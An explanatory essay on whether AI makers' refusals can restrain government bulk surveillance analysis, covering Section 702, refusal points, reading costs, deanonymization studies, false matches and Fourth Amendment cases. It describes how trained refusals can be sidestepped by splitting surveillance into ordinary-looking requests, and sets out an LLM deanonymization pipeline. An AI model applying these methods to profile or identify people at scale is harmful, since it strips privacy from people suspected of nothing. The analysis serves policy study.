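# Whether refusals by AI models and their makers can restrain bulk surveillance analysis

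## What bulk surveillance analysis is and where an AI company can refuse

Bulk surveillance analysis is the searching, reading, combining or scoring of records about large numbers of people, most of them suspected of nothing. Governments lawfully collect such records by intercepting messages, buying files from data brokers and copying public posts. An agency can store more than its staff can read. Language models, the AI systems that read and write text, reduce that shortage of readers, and a few private companies make the best ones.

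Some of those companies refuse part of the work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans, and the dispute went to court in early 2026. Other companies have accepted broader terms. A refusal may protect the people in the records, or it may only send the work to another supplier. The outcome depends largely on the company's position in the process and what it can see from there. The law, agencies and companies involved are mostly American.

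### From collection to action

Joan Pruitt, an invented person, imports second-hand furniture in Ohio. A weather app on her phone passes the phone's location to an advertising firm, which sells it to a data broker, which sells it to a government agency. Another broker sells the same agency a file of card purchases that includes hers. She also emails a shipping agent in Izmir about a late container, and US intelligence officers are watching the agent because they think he moves missile parts.

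At this point the government has collected her locations, her purchases and some of her messages by buying and intercepting data, neither of which required a warrant in her name. It then stores her records, possibly for years, alongside those of a great many other people, and nobody ever has to look at them.

Search is the step where an analyst or a program retrieves records. The analyst might type in Pruitt's phone number because a tip named her. He might instead ask for every phone that spent an hour near a certain warehouse in March and get four hundred, including hers. The second search is bulk analysis because it starts with everybody and produces suspects, instead of starting with a suspect.

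Somebody then has to read the results and work out what they mean. A warehouse visit, a van hire and an email with the words "it finally arrived" could point to a smuggling ring or to a furniture delivery. Language models change this stage most. Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* quotes a February 2026 statement in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that records of movements, browsing and associations are "scattered, individually innocuous data" that powerful AI can assemble into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life.

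Action is whatever follows, such as a report to another agency, a name on a watch list, or an interview at the airport. The US intelligence agencies' guide, *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, describes much the same sequence for intercepted messages, from targeting through collection and query to dissemination, after which some part of the government acts on the report.

### Bulk analysis without bulk collection

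Bulk collection is a narrower idea than bulk analysis. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, cites an October 2022 executive order that defines collection as bulk when an agency acquires large quantities of intercepted data without using discriminants, such as specific identifiers or search terms. An agency can collect in bulk and then look up a single phone number, or it can collect one target at a time, build up an enormous store of data, and analyze all of it.

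Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the best-documented example of the second arrangement. It lets US agencies compel American phone and internet companies to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad, without a warrant for each target. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA Court, approves the categories of intelligence and the procedures once a year, but not the individual targets.

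In PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), the board's staff take the official view that the programme is not "bulk" because analysts must choose each foreign target individually. It still had about 349,823 targets in 2025. Some of the people they write to are US persons, a legal term that chiefly means citizens and lawful permanent residents but also covers American corporations and some associations. When a target's correspondence brings in a US person's messages, as the shipping agent's brings in Pruitt's, the agencies call it incidental collection. They concede in their guide that they have not managed to devise an accurate estimate of how much of it there is.

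The staff find it reassuring that the government gets only those of Pruitt's messages that involve the target. The rest of her correspondence stays out of reach, so they repeat the board's earlier conclusion that Section 702 would be a poor tool for watching dissidents. This is a good argument that the programme alone gives an incomplete picture of any one American. It applies less well to searches across everything collected, or to agencies combining intercepted messages with purchased location data.

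Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, put the critics' case to Congress, arguing that the government also uses the programme as "a rich source of warrantless access to Americans' communications". She cited more than 13,000 known searches for Americans' information in 2024. The board's staff do not dispute the scale. Their counts for that year add up to 13,363 search terms tied to US persons, of which the FBI used 5,518 and three other agencies approved or used 7,845. The total for 2025 is 15,137. An analyst can run one term many times, so these totals are a poor guide to how much anybody read. The disagreement is mostly about different stages of the programme, as the staff call it targeted because of how communications are collected, while Goitein objects to how they are searched.

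Section 702, the programme's legal basis, lapsed on 12 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), but authorisations the FISA Court had already issued stay in force until they expire. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives 17 March 2027 as the date collection ends and describes a push to renew the law before then. Without renewal, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target.

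### Collection rules and use rules

A collection rule limits what data a government may obtain, and a use rule limits what it may do with data it already holds. The ban on targeting Americans under Section 702 is a collection rule. A fair number of use rules apply to Pruitt's emails once they are in the database.

One group of rules, called minimization procedures, restricts how long agencies keep information about US persons and how they share it. A report might replace Pruitt's name with "named U.S. person #1", and the agencies must delete raw data after a set period. Another rule bars the FBI and the Justice Department from using her incidentally collected messages to prosecute her, unless the case concerns national security or one of a few very serious crimes.

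Other use rules govern queries, which the agencies define as the use of one or more terms to retrieve raw Section 702 data from the system that stores it. The term might be a name, a number or an email address. The analyst must be looking for foreign intelligence, have a specific factual basis for expecting to find it, and frame the query so that it does not pull in unnecessary material. A query on Pruitt's number might pass if the tip about her was decent. A query by an analyst who was merely curious about furniture importers would fail because it lacked a specific factual basis.

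Once the data has been collected, protection depends mainly on these rules, because the collection rule limits only what is gathered. The board's staff point out that a query brings in no new communications. Defenders of the programme therefore see searching as a modest step, while critics answer that it is the step at which the government turns to a particular American. The courts have not settled whether searches on Americans require a warrant. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that a federal appeals court opinion in 2019 and a district court ruling in December 2024 lent support to a warrant requirement, and that the FISA Court has rejected one.

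Pruitt's locations and purchases have much less legal protection. The government can buy them without a warrant, partly because of the third-party doctrine, the rule that people generally lose constitutional protection for what they hand to a company. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* reports that few statutes limit how the government analyzes the data once it has it. The rules that do exist tend to come from the agencies themselves. For instance, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in January 2021 that its staff needed permission to query American phone locations in its commercial data, and had received it five times in two and a half years. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the department has enough policy on AI and autonomous weapons to avoid a vacuum. He may be right about the amount of policy, but a department can rewrite its own policy, and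 outsiders may not hear of it.

The query rules also fit language models poorly, because they assume an analyst who types in a term. Justice Department auditors told the board's staff of anecdotal reports that FBI personnel may be reading Section 702 data by hand instead of running queries. The staff worried that this could be highly inefficient, but it would not be for a language model. *Security Without a Blank Check*, a paper from the advocacy group ARI, describes a hypothetical model that continuously scans the database for certain sentiments or attributes and flags matches. The published definition of a query does not make clear whether such scanning would count as one. There is no public evidence that any agency does this. The American Prospect reported that Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, has said that the Section 702 programme does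 not use AI to analyse collected data and that its database holds nothing bought commercially. The software is classified, so outsiders cannot check his account.

### Where a company can refuse

An AI company has no say over whether the government obtains Pruitt's emails. It becomes involved later, when the emails are searched and read, and a refusal then works like a privately set rule on how the government may use them. Some people object to that on principle. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that in a democracy, neither the Pentagon nor a company, however well-intentioned, is a good choice to write these rules. But Congress has not written them, so company limits are among the few that exist. A company can apply its limits at four points.

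The earliest point at which a company can refuse is the contract, where it can prohibit certain uses of its model. The company knows what the contract says but cannot necessarily see what the customer then does. The wording also matters. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon bars the department from "intentionally" using the company's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and an article in *Just Security* raises the reasonable question of which unintentional uses would remain open. If an analyst searched for a foreign smuggler's contacts and the model read Pruitt's file along the way, the company could dispute whether that was intentional domestic surveillance, but only if it found out. A contract also lasts only as long as both sides want it. In its complaint against the government, Anthropic wrote that the department had agreed to the limits it later rejected.

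A trained refusal is a tendency to decline certain requests that the company instils in a model during training. It goes wherever the model goes, including onto a network the company cannot reach, and does not require anyone at the company to monitor use. Its weakness is that the model has only the request to judge by. "Summarise this importer's correspondence and list her regular contacts" looks like office work, and may not reveal that four hundred or four million other files are going through the same process.

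Filters and account bans work only when the company can monitor the machines the model runs on. A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into a model and what comes out, and can block it. A ban shuts out a customer whose pattern of use looks wrong, which is how a company might catch the four hundred files even if no single request looked suspicious. Neither works on a classified military network. Anthropic told an appeals court in April 2026 that it has no visibility into Claude there and no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. It also cannot manipulate the model once the Pentagon has deployed it, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in saying this because the government was accusing it of being a security risk, but by August the government had stopped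 disputing the point. A company that cannot interfere with a military system also cannot enforce its surveillance limits there.

The company's last and bluntest option is to end service. If the agency uses a model over the internet, the company can cut it off the same day. If the agency has a copy on its own network and the company cannot shut it down, ending service mainly deprives the agency of newer versions and engineering help. The company also loses any influence it had over the uses it did not object to.

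A refusal at any of these points is meaningful if it changes what the government analyses, how soon, at what cost, or how visibly. If the agency dropped the warehouse search, that would change what the government analyses. A six-month delay while the agency moves to another supplier would also be meaningful, but less so.

Procedural hurdles deserve more attention than they usually get as a restraint on surveillance. The number of US-person terms the FBI searched fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, after Congress and the bureau tightened the rules. Justice Department officials suggested that forms, audits and fear of discipline were among the reasons. Neither the department nor the FBI has studied the causes systematically, and the officials worried that the bureau had skipped some searches it should have run. Still, the drop is some evidence that modest hurdles can change how much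 an agency searches, even when the searches remain legal.

Visibility is the easiest effect for a refusal to produce and the easiest to overrate. Anthropic's dispute led people who have worked in government to publish questions for Congress in *Just Security*, including whether the FISA Court has a full description of the AI systems operating in the Section 702 program. Without the refusal, fewer people would have thought to ask. The questions would matter much more if someone in the government had to answer them. A refusal fails the test altogether if another company's model does the same work the next morning, at the same price, and nobody outside the agency learns of it.

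## What it costs to read a million people's records

Police once needed a team of officers to follow one person for a month, so they rarely did it. Justice Samuel Alito made this point in *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about a GPS tracker that police had attached to a suspect's car for 28 days. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". He joked that the same surveillance in the eighteenth century would have required a very tiny constable hiding in the coach. Alito gave no figures, but *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates the cost.

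"Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" bases its estimates on the pay of an FBI agent, about $50 an hour with benefits. Following a suspect covertly on foot takes about five agents, to cover every direction the suspect might turn, and costs $250 an hour. Using five cars costs $275 an hour. With a radio beeper hidden in the suspect's car, two agents in one vehicle can do the job for about $105 an hour. A GPS tracker needs agents only to fit and remove it, so 28 days of tracking cost $240, compared with $184,800 for the five cars. At 2009 rates, the phone company Sprint would supply a customer's location for $30 a month, or about four cents an hour.

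Bankston and Soltani argued that the old costs of surveillance had worked as a kind of right. They took the idea from the law professor Harry Surden, who calls such obstacles structural privacy rights. The law might allow police to tail an ordinary person for a month, but doing so was too expensive. They proposed that when a new technique costs a tenth as much as the old one or less, courts should treat its use as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy.

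They admit that the tenfold line is somewhat arbitrary, but it fits the cases they had. The Supreme Court had allowed police to follow a beeper on public roads, which costs more than a third as much as a covert tail by car, and had objected to GPS tracking, which costs less than a seven-hundredth as much. They answer the obvious complaint, that the rule penalises the police for being efficient, by saying that efficiency is welcome but a sudden large gain in police power needs new legal limits. The argument's legal weight now depends largely on *Carpenter v. United States*, a later case about phone location records.

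Their figures cover only the cost of obtaining a suspect's location, not the cost of reviewing it. In 2014, that review still meant paying somebody to look at a month of movements and interpret them. Language models reduce this second cost.

### What a model can work out from text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gave an early measurement of what language models save. The researchers spent 112 hours hand-labelling 520 public Reddit profiles, which contained 5,814 comments, with eight attributes such as age, income and place of birth. They then gave the comments to nine language models. The best, GPT-4, matched the human label on its first guess 85.5% of the time, although only the humans could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from. In one example, GPT-4 placed a commuter in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre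 drivers make there.

GPT-4 finished all the profiles in under half an hour for about $20, or roughly four cents a profile. At $20 an hour, the human work would have cost about $2,250, or $4.33 a profile.

The accuracy figure probably overstates the model's ability. Nobody checked the labels with the Reddit users, and the researchers picked forums where people tend to reveal things about themselves. Accuracy also ranged from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. But removing the obvious clues gave only partial protection. After a commercial tool deleted every place name it could find, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%. The models seldom refused the task. Meta's never did, and Google's had the highest refusal rate, at 10.7%, partly because some comments touched on subjects such as domestic violence that may have triggered other filters.

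In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify people by name, which goes further than guessing that somebody is a married nurse in Melbourne. They selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave what was left to an agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly declined to guess at the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might need hours.

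For larger groups, the researchers built a cheaper four-step process. A model first summarises what each account reveals about its owner. The system then converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, to quickly find the 100 accounts most similar to a given person. One model picks the most likely match from those, and a stronger model checks the choice. Finally, the system gives each match a confidence score and discards those below a threshold.

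The researchers tested this on 987 LinkedIn profiles, looking for each owner's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When 99% of its answers had to be right, the process found 45.1% of the accounts. An older method that compared lists of attributes, such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1%. The share the new process found fell fairly slowly as the number of candidates grew. When 90% of answers had to be right, it found 68.3% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. The researchers extrapolate that it would find about 45% among a million.

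The amount of text per person matters at least as much as the number of people. In another experiment, the researchers split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match them. They succeeded with 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, and with 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. An agency that adds another source to everyone's file therefore also makes the files easier to link.

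Lermen and colleagues accept that their success rates may be too high because people who publish their LinkedIn address are easier to find than people who are hiding. But a government has an advantage they lacked, because many of its records already carry a phone number, email address or card number, which ordinary software can use to join them without inferring anything.

### The price of fifty billion tokens

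Suppose an agency holds files on a million people, and each file contains 50,000 tokens. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of a word in English. Each file is then about 37,500 words, or roughly 75 single-spaced pages, and the whole collection is 50 billion tokens.

A person reading 250 words a minute would need two and a half hours to read Pruitt's file. At $50 an hour, the rate Bankston and Soltani used for an FBI agent, that would cost $125, and reading all million files would cost $125 million. About 960 agents, doing no other work, would need a year to read them.

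OpenAI's cheapest current tier, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026). Reading all the files at that price costs $5,000. The price tracker ModelIndex.ai lists the mid-range model at $2 and $10 (*GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed*, 2026) and the strongest at $8 and $40 (*GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). The table adds the cost of a 500-token note on each person.

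| Reader | Reading one million files | Reading and writing a note | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human at $50 an hour | $125,000,000 | not estimated | $125 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $400,000 | $420,000 | 42 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $100,000 | $105,000 | 10.5 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $5,000 | $5,250 | half a cent |

These totals are rough. A model that reasons at length before answering produces more tokens, and at 5,000 per file the Astra total rises to $600,000. Customers who can wait may pay less. OpenAI has listed a batch rate of $5 per million tokens read for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which would cut the cost of reading to $250,000. An agency that runs a model on its own classified network also has to pay for secure machines, so its real costs could be well above the list price. Astra's cost would have to be about 300 times higher to match that of the human readers. Bankston and Soltani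 asked courts to step in when the cost gap reaches a factor of ten.

No agency was going to spend the $125 million. Without a model, an agency would have searched for a few names and left nearly all the files unread. The saving is therefore partly notional, but with a model, a fairly junior official could propose reading everybody's file. The comparison also applies mainly to text. An ordinary database can already list every phone that spent an hour near a warehouse, and a language model is useful for reading the owners' emails and suggesting why they were there.

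Prices are also falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a paper for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

At that pace, a job that costs $105,000 today would cost about $8,100 in a year. The cost may well fall more slowly, because Roodman and Bye find that the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year once a level of performance has been available for two years. At that rate, the job would cost around $22,000 in a year. Their five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so they are at best a loose guide to the price of reading correspondence. Estimates also differ widely between tasks. *The Price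 of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test and about threefold on another.

The table suggests that one company's refusal would do little to restrain this work. If the maker of the cheapest model refuses, the agency pays the next supplier's price plus the cost of switching, and even the most expensive model in the table costs a third of one percent as much as human readers. Refusals would restore the cost of human readers only if every adequate model were unavailable.

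### False matches

The results can be unreliable even when reading the records is cheap. Suppose that 100 of the million people are smuggling missile parts, and that a very accurate model flags 99% of the smugglers (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else (its false-positive rate). It finds 99 smugglers and misses one, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent people.

The agency now has a list of 10,098 names, and fewer than one in a hundred belongs there. The general formula for the share of flags that are right, or precision, is:

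precision = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of real targets in the population, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate. With p at 0.0001, s at 0.99 and f at 0.01, precision is about 0.0098. It is this low almost entirely because p is so small. If half of the million were smugglers, 99% of the same model's flags would be right. For half the flags to be right with only 100 smugglers, the false-positive rate would have to fall from one in a hundred to about one in ten thousand.

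An agency can shorten the list by telling the model to flag only the cases it is surest of, but it will then miss more smugglers. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 has a match, which is as rare as 100 smugglers in a million people, their process could find about 9% of the matches, with nine out of ten of its answers correct. Similar performance on the smuggling search would produce a list of about ten names, nine of them correct.

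I would not build a screening programme on that number.

To be right nine times out of ten when matches are so rare, the process can make no more than about one false match per million accounts that have no true match. Lermen and colleagues tested 5,000 such accounts, so their estimate must rest on finding no false matches at that threshold. A true error rate of six in 10,000 could also produce no false matches in a test of that size, yet across a million people it would wrongly put about 600 on the list. They warn that estimates for very rare matches vary a lot.

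They also knew the correct answers, because they had removed the links themselves. An agency looking for smugglers, by contrast, may never learn how many it missed, or whether a person it flagged and then ignored was innocent, so it will struggle to measure its false-positive rate.

A second model could check the first one's work. Rereading the 10,098 flagged files with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $4,000. If the second model had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 98 smugglers and about 100 innocent people on the list. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though. Both models would probably flag an innocent importer who hires a van, visits the wrong warehouse and writes "it finally arrived", and for the same reasons. A second pass should still help, as the checking step did in the matching experiments, but less than it would if the mistakes were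 independent.

### Who pays for the checking

Even when reading the records is nearly free, an agency still has to acquire them. At Sprint's old rate of $30 a month per person, one month of locations for a million people would have cost $30 million, although a bulk buyer would likely pay less. This cost restrains an agency that wants a new source of data, but not one that already has the files, perhaps because it collected them for another purpose.

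Linking records that share a phone number costs almost nothing. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per account to identify the people behind anonymous accounts with a web-searching agent, and at that rate a million accounts would cost $1 million to $4 million. That is far more than the cost of reading the records, but the agency could save most of it by identifying only the people behind accounts it had already flagged.

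Human checking is harder to avoid. Having analysts read all 10,098 flagged files in full would take about 25,000 hours and cost $1.26 million, or about $12,750 for each smuggler found. That is 240 times the cost of having GPT-6 Luna read everyone's records and write the notes. An agency worried about missile parts might still consider it cheap, since a five-car tail on a single suspect costs $184,800 a month. Money alone probably would not stop the agency, but finding ten trained analysts for a year might be more of an obstacle.

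It could also check less carefully. Ten minutes on each name would cost about $84,000, but nobody can read 75 pages in that time. The analyst would mostly be reading the model's note on Pruitt, which gives the model's interpretation of the van and the warehouse and may leave out the invoices for armchairs. An analyst checking this way would catch obvious mistakes but tend to miss plausible ones.

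Whether an agency pays for proper checking depends a good deal on who suffers from a mistake. A prosecutor who charges Pruitt has to produce evidence that her lawyer can attack, so the government has a reason to read her file first. If the only consequence is a longer interview every time she flies, nearly all the burden falls on her, and she may never find out why. The agency has more to fear from the smuggler it missed than from the 9,999 people it bothered. Under those conditions, the expense of checking is more likely to lead the agency to act on unchecked results than to restrain bulk analysis.

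There is little evidence on how often this happens. *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, describes police in Arkansas detaining at gunpoint a young couple with a baby after a licence-plate reader wrongly flagged their car as stolen. A plate reader is much simpler than a language model, and one incident can't establish an error rate, but it shows that police can draw guns because of a false match before anyone corrects it.

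*Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes capping how many searches and seizures the police may carry out in a given period, which could give an agency a reason to pay for careful checking. If it could interview only 500 people a year, each innocent person it stopped would leave one fewer interview for a smuggler. To limit the reading of files as well, the cap would have to count a model's pass through a million files as a million searches. If the pass counted as one search, the agency could still read everyone's file and would only have to be more selective about whom it stopped.

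## Carpenter v. United States and the law on combined records

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, determines whether a model's pass through a million files counts as a million searches, one or none. Officers who search for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant, which a judge may issue only if they show probable cause and describe what they want to search. If their conduct is not legally a search, they need neither a warrant nor probable cause. Since *Katz v. United States*, a 1967 case about a bugged telephone booth, the Supreme Court has decided what counts as a search mainly by asking whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society would accept as reasonable.

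Nearly all the cases since Carpenter are about how the government obtained information. Judges have said far less about what it may do with the information afterwards, which is the question that matters for bulk analysis.

### Records in a company's hands

In the early 1970s, Treasury agents suspected a Georgia man, Mitch Miller, of running an illegal whiskey still. They obtained his cheques and deposit slips from his banks by subpoena, which does not require probable cause. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Miller had no reasonable expectation of privacy in those records, reasoning that he had voluntarily given the information to the banks, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and had taken the risk that they would pass it on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a man dialled from his home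 telephone. The phone company had recorded them for the police after a robbery victim began getting threatening calls.

Those two decisions created the third-party doctrine, which lets the government get records of Joan Pruitt's card purchases without a warrant. A bank customer's cheques in 1976 might have shown payments for rent and the dentist, while Pruitt's card statement shows most of what she did on a Saturday.

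Orin Kerr, a law professor at Stanford, has defended the doctrine by arguing that without it criminals could use companies as go-betweens to hide the parts of a crime that once had to happen in public. Justice Alito also defended it, in his dissent in the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about phone locations. He argued that a bank is a party to the customer's business, not a neutral custodian of his papers. In the same case, Justice Neil Gorsuch asked whether anybody seriously thinks most Americans expect no privacy in what their banks, pharmacists and doctors hold. Congress evidently had some doubts about the doctrine, because it passed laws in 1978 and 1986 limiting how agencies obtain bank records and dialled numbers, though these laws mostly govern collection.

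### Adding up a person's movements

The mosaic theory began with the *Jones* case, in which FBI agents and Washington police used GPS to track Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner they suspected of dealing cocaine, for four weeks. The government relied on *United States v. Knotts* (1983), a case about a tracking beeper, in which the Supreme Court had reasoned that a driver on public roads shows his movements to anyone who looks. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Introduces “Mosaic Theory” Of Fourth Amendment* noted that three federal appeals courts had already accepted that argument for GPS.

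The federal appeals court in Washington rejected it in 2010 in *United States v. Maynard*, named after Jones's co-defendant. Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Privacy Expectations in the Use of GPS Tracking Devices* (2010) sets out the reasoning. Jones had not actually exposed a month of movements to the public, because the chance that any stranger would see all of them was "effectively nil". Nor had he exposed them in effect by making each trip in the open, because the whole of a person's movements reveals more than the separate trips do. The judges gave the example of a woman who visits a gynaecologist and, a few weeks later, a shop selling baby supplies. Neither visit reveals much alone, but together they suggest a pregnancy.

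Sentelle (2010), the court's chief judge, disagreed. He argued that if Jones had no expectation of privacy in any one trip, he had none in all the trips combined, because a sum of zeroes is zero. Three colleagues joined his dissent from the court's refusal to rehear the case, including Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice.

Sentelle's arithmetic holds only if the privacy lost through a series of observations equals the sum of what is lost through each one. The gynaecologist example suggests that it doesn't, since the inference depends on knowing about both visits. But he was right that the theory required courts to do something unusual, which was to find a search in a series of acts that were each legal.

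When the case reached the Supreme Court in 2012, a majority ruled for Jones on the narrower ground that the police had trespassed on his car by attaching the tracker. Five justices also wrote or joined separate opinions that came close to *Maynard*. Alito, writing for four of them, said that long-term GPS monitoring intrudes on privacy in most investigations. He did not say when the intrusion begins, only that four weeks was surely too long. Justice Sonia Sotomayor went further, writing that even short monitoring could reveal a person's political, religious and sexual associations. She also suggested that the Court might have to reconsider the third-party doctrine.

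### Carpenter and the Baltimore planes

Timothy Carpenter's phone company recorded roughly where he was whenever his phone connected to a cell tower. After a series of armed robberies of electronics and phone shops around Detroit, the FBI identified him as a suspect, and prosecutors asked for those records. According to Justia's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the law they used required only "reasonable grounds" for believing the records were relevant to an investigation, which is a lower standard than probable cause.

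One order sought 152 days of records from MetroPCS, which produced 127 days' worth. Another sought seven days from Sprint, which produced two. The UNC School of Government's *Carpenter v. United States* gives the total as 12,898 location points, or about 101 a day. The points placed Carpenter's phone near four of the robberies.

The Supreme Court ruled for Carpenter in 2018 by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of their physical movements, and that the government invaded it when it obtained the records. The Court declined to apply the third-party doctrine because a log of everywhere a phone has been is far more revealing than a list of dialled numbers, and because the owner does not share it in any ordinary sense. A phone creates the log whenever it is switched on, and modern life is hard to manage without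 a phone. The police would generally need a warrant to obtain such records.

The government argued that phone-mast records were too imprecise to reveal much, because an investigator had to combine them with other information to work out where Carpenter had been. Roberts answered that the need for an inference does not stop something from being a search. His answer supports the mosaic theory, but it explains why obtaining the records was a search. He did not say that drawing the inference would be a separate search.

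The Court called its decision in *Carpenter* narrow. It held that getting seven days of cell-phone location records was a search and reserved judgment on shorter periods. It did not decide whether police could collect the records of every phone that had used a particular mast. It left *Miller* and *Smith* in force and did not restrict ordinary security cameras. It also did not consider collection for foreign affairs or national security, which covers much of what intelligence agencies do.

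A surveillance programme in Baltimore soon tested how far the reasoning in Carpenter extended. For six months in 2020, a contractor flew camera planes over the city in daylight, photographing about 90% of it every second. Each person appeared as a dot too small to recognise. When somebody reported a shooting or a robbery, analysts could use the stored pictures to trace the dots at the scene to where they had come from and where they went afterwards.

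The city argued that the dots were anonymous and that tracks broke off at night. In June 2021 the full Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled against the city in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* by eight votes to seven. The majority thought analysts could often identify the person behind a dot by seeing which house it left every morning, or by checking street cameras and licence-plate readers along its route. It held that accessing the stored images was a search. The dissenters saw the tracking as short-term, anonymous and aimed at serious violence, which was common in Baltimore.

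This case comes closer than any other location case to treating analysis as a search, because the majority considered what police could deduce by combining the pictures with records they already had. The ruling's reach is modest because it binds federal courts in only five states and concerned a programme the city had set up specifically to record everyone, not a database an agency had filled through purchases or lawful interception.

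### Chatrie and the two-hour window

Okello Chatrie robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 in May 2019. Police had footage of a man on a phone but no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were near a place at a given time. They served it on Google, whose Location History service recorded users' positions about every two minutes. Google first gave police location data, without names, for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during a one-hour period. It then gave them two hours of movements for nine of those users, including movements outside that radius. Finally, it gave them three users' names, including Chatrie's.

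A geofence warrant runs the warehouse search from Pruitt's case on Google's database instead of the agency's own. Google received 982 of these warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that obtaining Chatrie's data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, including Kavanaugh. Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have reached it by treating the data as Chatrie's property. Kagan rejected the government's two main arguments.

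They said that two hours is too short to reveal much about a life. Kagan replied that two hours is enough to show a visit to a psychiatrist, a criminal defence lawyer or a political rally, and that an intrusion need not last a minimum time for the amendment to apply. She wrote that a short extract is little comfort when officials can choose it from a complete record, because choosing the right two hours in hindsight is more a convenience for the government than a limit on its power.

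They also said that Chatrie had chosen to switch Location History on, which made it a voluntary disclosure like Miller's cheques. Kagan pointed out that Google had pestered users to enable it, sometimes warning that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise. Almost everything people do on a smartphone also involves opting in to something. Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026) explains that the Court refused to grant protection app by app.

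*Chatrie* therefore removed two limits on *Carpenter*, the seven-day period and the requirement that the phone create the record automatically. If a federal agency ordered Pruitt's weather app to hand over one afternoon of her locations, it would now generally need a warrant. Kagan did not decide whether the warrant in Chatrie's case was valid. Chatrie may well lose even if it was invalid, because courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant they reasonably trusted. Carpenter also lost on good-faith grounds after the Supreme Court ruled in his favor.

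Legal commentators disagree about how much the decision changed. Kerr, in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, called the opinion surprising and expansive, and thought people might now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than at home. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls it narrow and incremental. Kerr has the stronger argument where the police demand phone data from a company, but Just Security's view is more accurate for data the government gets in other ways, because the decision does not address buying the same information from a broker, as the article points out.

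Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in a separate opinion that police had at first asked for the wider movements and account details of all 19 users, and that nothing in the warrant stopped them. They cut the list only because Google insisted, which kept the wider movements of ten people private. In July 2025, about a year before the Court ruled, Google ended its role in such searches by moving Location History from its servers to users' devices. Google says it could no longer answer such warrants after that.

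### How long, which records, how grouped

Kerr has been the mosaic theory's most persistent critic. In *Applying the Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011), he asked how much surveillance counts as a search after *Maynard*. An officer tailing a suspect needs to know whether he will need a warrant the next day, but under the mosaic theory he might find out only when a judge looked back at the whole investigation.

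Alito replied in *Jones* that courts need not find the exact line when a case is well past it, and that officers who are unsure can ask for a warrant. That advice is reasonable for a detective with one suspect, but less useful for an agency that wants to know whether it may keep a database.

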